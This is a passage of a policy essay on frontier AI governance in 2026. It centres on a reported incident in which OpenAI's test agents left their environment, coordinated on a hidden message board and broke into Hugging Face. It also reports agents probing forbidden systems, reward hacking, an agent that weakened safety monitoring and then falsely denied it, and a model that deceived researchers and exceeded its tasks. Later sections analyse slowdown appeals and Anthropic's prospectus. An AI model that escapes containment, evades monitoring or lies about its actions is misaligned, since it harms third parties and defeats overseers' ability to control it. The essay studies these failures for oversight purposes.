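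Christiano's appointment may also help the foundation become more independent. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two of the foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the company's board within a year. Christiano would count as the second if he serves only the foundation. He may not count under California's version of the requirement, which refers to a "current" director and may mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025.

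OpenAI's written rules are weaker than the committee's powers. Its Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of danger until it has adequate safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain points out that the new document omits this commitment. The new document also says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders, while the older framework provides for outside testing. As with Anthropic's two policies, California can probably enforce only the weaker document.

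Since January 2026, SB 53 has also barred AI developers in California from using contracts or retaliation to stop staff who manage critical safety risks from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. The law does not protect a researcher who takes the same concern to a journalist or to an outside group such as METR. Large developers must also let these employees report dangers anonymously, and must pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. A director might then learn about a skipped safety review from a report rather than from a chance conversation with an employee.

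## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of several companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, but about six weeks earlier some of its staff had seen agents doing things they were not allowed to do. OpenAI's handling of that warning and the later ones is a good test of whether Vaughan's account of NASA also describes an AI company.

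### What OpenAI knew, and when

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. The same day, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which gives the results of its parallel investigation with the research group Redwood Research. Three investigators had spent six days at OpenAI, studying what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the earlier incidents during training, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

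OpenAI is therefore the only source for most of what its staff knew. It has a reason to make them look good, but much of its chronology is embarrassing, which makes it more believable.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent in training tried to get internet access it had been denied, and others began leaving each other messages | Apparently nobody |
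| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw this and some of the messages, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant they were |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 4–7 July | An internal service failed, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the service and resumed the tests |
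| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–21 July | A security tool flagged new activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and told the public the next day |

The earliest related trace OpenAI found dates from 20 April, almost 12 weeks before the break-in. The alert of 27 June came exactly two weeks before the break-in, and the service failed a week after the alert.

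Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, according to KQED. OpenAI found out partly by luck, because the 19 July alert was about what the agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, there might have been no alert. Hugging Face would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

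METR counted about 1,200 agents on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate.

METR's independence had limits. OpenAI could remove anything from METR's report that was not already public, although METR says the report mentions every important omission. METR also said that some judgment calls in the drafting were affected by its worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but it stands by its conclusions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation even more alarming than the new details about the agents.

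### How far Vaughan's sequence fits

At NASA, engineers noticed a sign of danger, analyzed it until it looked acceptable, and then used that conclusion as a precedent. The decision of 27 June closely followed the first part of this sequence. The on-call staff investigated the alert and correctly traced the activity to its source. The test asked agents to break into software, with some safeguards switched off, so behavior that would have been alarming elsewhere probably looked like part of the exercise. But the staff had also found agents using an internal service as a message board, which was not part of the exercise, and they still saw no need to stop.

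In early July, OpenAI took the failed service offline the day responders discovered the problem, so nobody was treating it as acceptable. But the responders repaired the particular weakness the agents had used without recognizing that agents from separate tests were working together. On the shuttle, NASA had similarly fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims but kept the design that made the joint open. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

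OpenAI also had a familiar name, "reward hacking", for much of what the agents were doing. The term means getting a good score in a way the designers did not intend, and OpenAI's technical report calls it a common problem in all current frontier models. A familiar label can make a new and more serious case look like more of the same. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the breach, it found that attempts to probe forbidden systems had become more frequent during one of the runs that produced the main model involved. Data sharing between agents meant to be separate had also risen sharply. The records existed before the breach, much as NASA already had the data on cold launches and damaged rings, but nobody had put them together.

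Other parts of Vaughan's account fit this case badly. One group at NASA came to accept the burned rings over several years, whereas only about six weeks passed at OpenAI between the first sighting and the break-in, and the people who saw the warnings do not seem to have formed a group. There is no sign that the on-call staff in June knew what the internal team had seen in May, or that anyone cited the June decision as a precedent in July. The June responders had identified a message board, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not realize it existed. This is structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone lowering a standard.

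Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that OpenAI missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Poor monitoring is enough to explain the signs it missed. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for trouble, but it was not running the software on these tests, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company says the version it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had tuned that version with the benefit of hindsight.

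Without knowing what the staff were thinking, it is harder to explain why OpenAI did not act on the signs it saw. The on-call staff might have stopped seeing such behavior as a problem, misread this case, or been unsure whether they had the authority to stop an expensive test. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules left some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company's report does not give any employee's reasoning. Vaughan could study NASA's rules and interview the people who applied them, but nobody outside OpenAI has been able to do the same for the decision of 27 June.

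OpenAI's two accounts also differ by one word. In its technical report, the company concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while in a blog post published the same day it says they "should" have. By writing "should", OpenAI admits that it fell short of a standard, which a group that had fully normalized the behavior would find hard to see.

### The employees who warned about monitoring

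Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures.

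This is strong evidence of production pressure. It also counts against normalization and structural secrecy as complete explanations, because insiders named the problem and the people in charge heard about it. The executives did not know about the message board, but they had turned down a request for monitoring that might have revealed it.

The emails do not show that a release date caused the breach. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for the public, so the schedule may have had little effect on how OpenAI tested it. The other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, did become a product. The Times saw the messages, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the two employees. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, includes a reply from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the company takes every safety concern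 seriously and has channels for reporting them.

According to the same summary, employees said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. So the warning may have reached the people who could act on it but not the chief executive.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said that some staff had raised concerns about security even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. If they are right, weak security had several years to become normal, though the complaints also show that some employees never accepted it.

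### What OpenAI stopped and what it continued

OpenAI's response to the breach is the best evidence that drift alone doesn't explain why AI companies keep building. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. In early August, staff said at a security conference that the company had slowed testing while it improved its defenses, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

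On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. Astra had no part in the breach.

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development for safety reasons. Smaller training runs, tests, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Eight days later that run was still on hold, with no start date given, and other research was slowly resuming under new controls.

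OpenAI said that the new controls would add an average of 20 percent to the computing needed for the affected parts of training. On the same computers, a run that used to take ten weeks would take twelve. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The most important change may be to how staff respond to an alarm. When the monitoring software raises one of its most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, the on-call staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, which would not be a sufficient reason under the new rule. Thiokol's engineers lost a similar protection the night before the Challenger launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

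Staff could still gradually stop following the new rule. If only one severe alert in 50 is real, a responder who dismisses every alert will be right 98 percent of the time, and each dismissal will save the company an expensive interruption. After a few months, experienced staff might sincerely believe they can recognize a false alarm at a glance. NASA's 24 successful launches encouraged the same confidence.

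### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the urgency to both the breach and Astra. If Astra was the main reason, the pause is evidence against decoupling, because the Preparedness Framework's written rule for critical models would have interrupted valuable work. But OpenAI was also facing embarrassing publicity and angry legislators, and a pause would have been sensible public relations even without a policy. The two causes arose within three weeks of each other, so outsiders cannot easily separate them.

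On the day it announced the pause, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The timing is a reason to compare the old and new versions closely, because Anthropic had relaxed several of its own requirements at about the time it had to meet them. A company might also reasonably revise a rule after using it for the first time.

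OpenAI did not wait for its rivals. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had said it would not have to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. OpenAI's decision to go first is some evidence that fear of competitors does not dictate everything it does. The evidence is only modest, because a company is unlikely to lose its place at the frontier in two weeks, especially if it keeps working on its products.

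OpenAI soon resumed its releases. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level, the highest level of danger in its framework. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later, followed by GPT-6 Sol and Luna. This speed does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate, since OpenAI had been working on them since at least early August, but reaching the critical level delayed the product by only weeks.

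At the end of September OpenAI held back a more valuable release, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October and expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had canceled the launch, while Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as a delay. Either way, staff saw behavior much like the warning signs of May and June, and this time the company changed its plans because of it. That is the opposite of what normalization predicts, although OpenAI was under far more scrutiny in September than in June.

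### Whether publishing incidents makes them normal

By the end of September, according to 杨's summary, there were more than ten known cases in which OpenAI's systems had misbehaved without being instructed to. Some had tried to break into organizations' computer systems, including the websites of US government agencies, and others had hidden their mistakes or invented data. Fortune reported that by 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu, notes that its rivals Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents by early August, and Google later disclosed one too.

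Publishing incidents should make them less normal in one way, because the reports reach people who do not share the company's habits, such as security researchers and the owners of the systems that the agents attacked. These outsiders can object to something that insiders no longer find strange. Other companies can also look for the same behavior in their own models.

But recording an incident does not by itself stop people from accepting it. NASA recorded the burned rings in its flight reviews, and the records became part of the argument that the damage was acceptable. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators with METR and Redwood Research, writing in a personal capacity, called the breach "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. When every leading company has a list of incidents, though, a new one may seem like an ordinary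 part of building AI, and a warning is much less useful if the public has already heard 19 similar ones.

The number of published cases is also a poor guide to which company is safest. Suppose two companies each have 25 incidents in a year, and one detects and publishes 80 percent of them while the other detects and publishes only 20 percent. The first will report 20 incidents and the second five, so the more careful company will look four times as dangerous. Its lawyers may reasonably question whether it should publish at all. METR had this problem in mind when it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators. It wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If every company had to do this, the honest ones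 would be at less of a disadvantage.

A company's explanation of an incident may matter more than whether it discloses the incident. On 20 October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the behavior might be "benign", the result of too much persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. The word "benign" resembles Thiokol's "not desirable but is acceptable". Unlike Thiokol, OpenAI admitted that it did not understand what had gone wrong, and that admission is harder to turn into a precedent than a reassuring explanation would be.

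Though modest in scale, these two cases also threaten OpenAI's reforms directly. The rule that staff must pause a run within 30 minutes works only if the monitoring software raises an alert, and these agents had interfered with monitoring. OpenAI could make its disclosures more informative by publishing how many severe alerts it receives and how often staff stop a run because of them. If similar alerts led to fewer pauses over time, outsiders could see the standard weakening before another company had to report a break-in.

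## The 2026 appeals for a coordinated slowdown

OpenAI paused some of its training on its own in August 2026. By then, people at several leading companies were asking for a coordinated slowdown, in which developers slow down together under terms each can check. They published four appeals between June and September. In the first two, they asked for the ability to slow down later, and in the last two, they argued that companies should start at once or very soon.

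### Asking for the option

In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase. People still chose the goals, but Favaro and Clark thought AI might eventually design its own successors, and that people might then lose control of it.

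They argued that developers should be able to slow or briefly halt frontier work so that society and alignment research could keep up, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet. They wrote that if developers had a way to verify each other's restraint, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as the others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

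These terms are demanding, because a single capable company that kept going, in any country, would free Anthropic to continue too. "Expect" is also weaker than "promise". Fudan University in Shanghai also published a piece describing the proposal as conditional and collective. Favaro and Clark acknowledged that one company could pause immediately on its own, but they thought this would mainly change which company was ahead.

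The second appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. The signers asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

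Everyone who signed worked at a frontier company, unlike most signers of the 2023 call for a six-month pause, but they asked for much less. They requested a way to slow AI development, and a person could sign while believing that nobody should use it for years.

### OpenAI's chief scientist on both sides of the question

The third appeal came on 6 September, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only days before, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

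Pachocki worries most that models may not carry the values they learn in training into new situations. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but broke other rules they had learned elsewhere. Researchers have no good theory of when this will happen, so they have to watch what models do. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning that models write down before they act, and Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and other work that developers have to supervise, which may teach them to write what the supervisor wants to see. They are also getting better at controlling their reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any down.

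In the same essay, he says that OpenAI directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". The company evidently could have chosen another direction, since it has put off making its models better at mathematics research to work on self-improvement and automated alignment research, which it considers more urgent.

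Pachocki adds that he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. This is consistent, because the best policy for one company while its rivals race may be bad for all of them together. But OpenAI reasoned the same way around 2017, when it sought far more computing power than it had planned because it believed that was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence what AI did to the world. If a company must always stay at the frontier, its rivals effectively set its speed. Pachocki does say that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own "as needed", but he gives no threshold.

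He thinks defense is the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and defenders have a short time to use the best models to secure critical systems. Later, he expects some AI agents to pursue their own objectives and to trick, bargain with or blackmail people. Only powerful, aligned AI could respond to such agents in real time or invent new kinds of protection.

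The argument is strong when applied to attackers who would ignore any agreement. It is weaker as a reason for the leading companies to hurry. Defenders need better models than attackers have, and a slowdown by everyone at the frontier would also delay the most dangerous attackers. Defensive models must also be aligned, a problem Pachocki says nobody has solved, and OpenAI's own agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Pachocki concedes part of this, writing that defense must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

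He wants governments or outside auditors to enforce minimum safety standards that a company must meet before continuing development. Until those exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, made the most direct request of the four: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

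His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

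Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step would let outsiders see how fast the company was moving but would not slow it down. Amodei also specified that pacing does not mean halting training. So although this appeal called most clearly for an immediate slowdown, the slowdown itself would come only from steps that depend on other people.

### Two games that look alike

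Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a common view that such appeals are necessary because a company would do worse by slowing down alone than by continuing. This is true in two games, but a conditional promise to slow down works in only one of them. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is company A's payoff, the second is company B's, and higher is better.

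In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by racing whatever the other does.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In an assurance game, each company prefers to slow if the other does.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The tables differ only in what a company gets by racing while the other slows, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the assurance game.

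In the assurance game, if B slows, A wants to keep its promise to slow too, because it gets 3 by slowing and only 2 by racing. If *p* is the chance that B slows, A expects 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should slow when *p* is above one half. A therefore needs only enough confidence that B has slowed, which verification can provide.

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification lets A confirm that B has slowed, but A can then gain a point by breaking its own promise. Both companies know this, so neither should believe the other. They also need a penalty. If a regulator could reliably take two points from any company that raced, a company would get 3 points for slowing and 2 for racing if the other slowed, and 0 for slowing and −1 for racing if the other raced. Each would therefore slow whatever the other did.

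Verification can help in a prisoner's dilemma if the companies play many rounds. Suppose each slows until it sees the other race, and then races forever. With these payoffs, neither gains by cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, self-interested firms sustain a safe pace in a similar way. But recursive self-improvement might give a cheater a lead that nobody could close, leaving no later round in which to punish it.

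An assurance game can also fail when there are many players. If A would get −2 instead of 0 for slowing alone, it would slow only if it were more than 75 percent confident that the others would too. With four rivals who each had an independent 90 percent chance of slowing, the chance that all four would slow is only 66 percent. If one holdout was enough to spoil the slowdown, A would race, even though every company preferred to slow together.

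### Which game the companies are in

The answer depends partly on how dangerous a company thinks racing is and partly on how much it would mind a rival winning. Suppose a company that races alone is sure to win but faces a 25 percent risk of catastrophe. If it and its rival both slow, each has an even chance of winning and the risk is 5 percent. If the company values its own success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and its rival's success at *v*, racing alone is worth 0.75 and slowing together is worth 0.95 × (1 + *v*)/2. Slowing together is the better choice when *v* is above about 0.58.

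A company that thinks its rival's success would be at least 58 percent as good as its own should therefore want to slow if the rival does. A company that fears its rival more still has an incentive to race, even if it believes the danger is real. OpenAI's founders feared that DeepMind's leader could create a dictatorship, which implies a low *v*. Amodei probably puts *v* fairly high for another American company but very low for an authoritarian state. The race among American companies could then be an assurance game, while the race between the United States and China is closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

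The appeals don't show which game the companies are in. In either, a company gains when its rival slows, so even a company that planned to cheat would call for everyone to slow down. Favaro and Clark's essay contains evidence for both games. They expect that Anthropic would match a verified slowdown, as in an assurance game, but they also warn that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous" because a company that continued in secret could take the lead. Both claims can be true if companies are tempted to cheat only while cheating is hard to detect.

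Critics think the appeals serve the companies that make them. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic made its June appeal days after filing confidentially to go public, and that critics have long accused it of "doom marketing". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and objects to letting the industry police itself. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit whichever company was ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

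That does not explain why companies behind Anthropic liked the idea. Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favorably, and Musk does not expect to catch up until 2027. A follower would gain from a slowdown if only the leaders obeyed it, so his support is weak evidence too. Altman accepted that a greater focus on safety would require some sacrifice, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). But the sacrifice may have been unusually small that month. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that when Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals, the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause could have freed computers to serve paying customers.

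### China, competition law and lobbying

The American government's usual objection to slowing down is that China would not. In early November, President Trump said that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). Amodei accepts the premise. In his second essay on pacing, published on 30 November, he rejects a full stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

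Amodei and the administration disagree about how much caution the American lead allows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes Amodei's answer as saying that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei supports three bills to tighten chip controls. Such a lead allows a short slowdown, since a country that is eight months ahead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. It does not easily allow the extra year or two Amodei wanted in September. If the lead is shorter than that, he needs either chip controls that hold China back by the difference or an agreement with China.

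An agreement with China would be hard to check. Favaro and Clark point out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that its main inputs have many innocent uses. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as proof that rivals can verify restraint, but such arrangements took decades to build. Without them, a country can keep racing after its rival has stopped, as the Allies did when they spent most of the Manhattan Project's money after Germany had decided against a large bomb program. One small beginning is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up with China.

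American companies also face a legal obstacle at home. Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers usually suffer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that it might prevent even a verified pause for safety. The obstacle depends on how companies coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for frontier developers, describes four versions:

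- Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions.
- They hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails its tests.
- The law requires every developer to run tests and to pause if they reveal dangerous capabilities.

The legal risk is greatest in the second and third versions, where competitors make a private agreement. The first involves no agreement, and the law would require the fourth. Amodei has asked for an American waiver, but Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that companies have nobody in Europe to ask for one. The fourth version is also the only one that would supply the penalty for defecting that companies in a prisoner's dilemma need.

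Companies' requests to legislators are therefore better evidence of their motives than their appeals are. A company that would slow down if its rivals had to do the same should welcome a law that binds them all. OpenAI opposed California's safety law before it passed and asked the state to strengthen it only after the Hugging Face breach. In between, on 2 June 2026, it proposed a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes this plan as "reverse federalism". Such a law could strengthen safety rules across the country, or it could weaken them if it prevented states from going further.

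Amodei says a federal law should set a minimum standard, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm caused by their carelessness. In June, he also promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's bill on testing frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The accusation may be fair, because a large company can afford audits more easily than a small one. But Amodei also wants the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and that power would threaten Anthropic's most valuable products first.

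### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei published his plan, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Amodei says the accord recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

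The accord later gained deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

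None of these deadlines limits how quickly a company may develop AI. They could still make a later slowdown easier, since each company needs a way to check whether its rivals have slowed. Auditors can provide that only if the companies they audit let them examine training as well as finished products, and let them share their findings with others.

### Whether anyone slowed when a rival did

Anthropic did not announce a matching pause when OpenAI paused part of its training in August. This counts only slightly against the strategic argument, because Anthropic's offer in June applied only if all developers near the frontier verifiably slowed. OpenAI's pause was short and partial, and no outsider had verified it.

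The companies matched each other more readily on openness. On the day Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Constantin. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. This exchange fits an assurance game but does not show that the companies are in one, because a company gives up far less by letting evaluators in than by delaying a model.

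AI company leaders have found it harder to agree on a limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be difficult. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman called for companies to agree on how smart AI may become, with safeguards before each step up. Such a limit would be hard to enforce. Pachocki had written in September that it was becoming harder to know exactly how capable a model is.

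The same day, Amodei proposed a limit easier to check, a legally required wait before a company may use a new frontier model to improve its successors. He suggested 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer.

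Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of 14 days almost too inadequate for words. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will come between the start of recursive self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

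Both the strategic argument and self-interest predict the gap between the two waiting periods. A company that fears falling behind will accept a long delay if the law imposes it on everyone, but only a short one if it has to act alone. A self-interested company would do the same, since a short delay does it little harm and a law may never pass. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model until January, while Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits that day but not a matching delay at OpenAI. If evaluators are working inside both companies by the next such delay, they could confirm it to the other side, and a rival that kept its own schedule could no longer say that it had no way of knowing whether the delay was real.

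## Anthropic's share offering and the dispute among its staff

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei announced that the company would delay its next model. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It contains much better evidence about money and control than the founders' essays do. That autumn, people inside and outside the company were also arguing about whether anyone who cares about safety should work there.

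### What Anthropic told investors about the danger

About 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The company wrote that people inside and outside it had raised concerns that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It conceded that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people had already got around some of them.

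Lawyers list every risk they can think of, so the warning reveals little about what Anthropic's leaders believe. Its wording is more revealing, because it reports other people's concerns, whereas Amodei himself has put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to look like a normal business. If he is right, the warnings are less likely to be marketing, since a company that frightened people to attract investors would be unlikely to tone down its warnings when asking those investors for $81 billion.

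Anthropic was more direct about its dependence on its own models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A misaligned model could therefore spoil the work meant to detect misalignment. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anthropic's researchers may come to depend on the models they are supposed to check, as NASA's safety officials depended on the engineers they oversaw. Changing who the researchers report to would not remove that dependence.

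The company also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, so everyone else would bear the rest of the harm. Even a rational, selfish owner would therefore accept more danger than the public should.

Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that its business will lose to competitors without it. He also concludes that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would take the other steps in Amodei's September plan only if the industry did too. About a month later, Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for other companies to do the same. The prospectus may understate Anthropic's willingness to slow down, since a promise of restraint there could become grounds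 for a lawsuit.

### Why stopping gets more expensive

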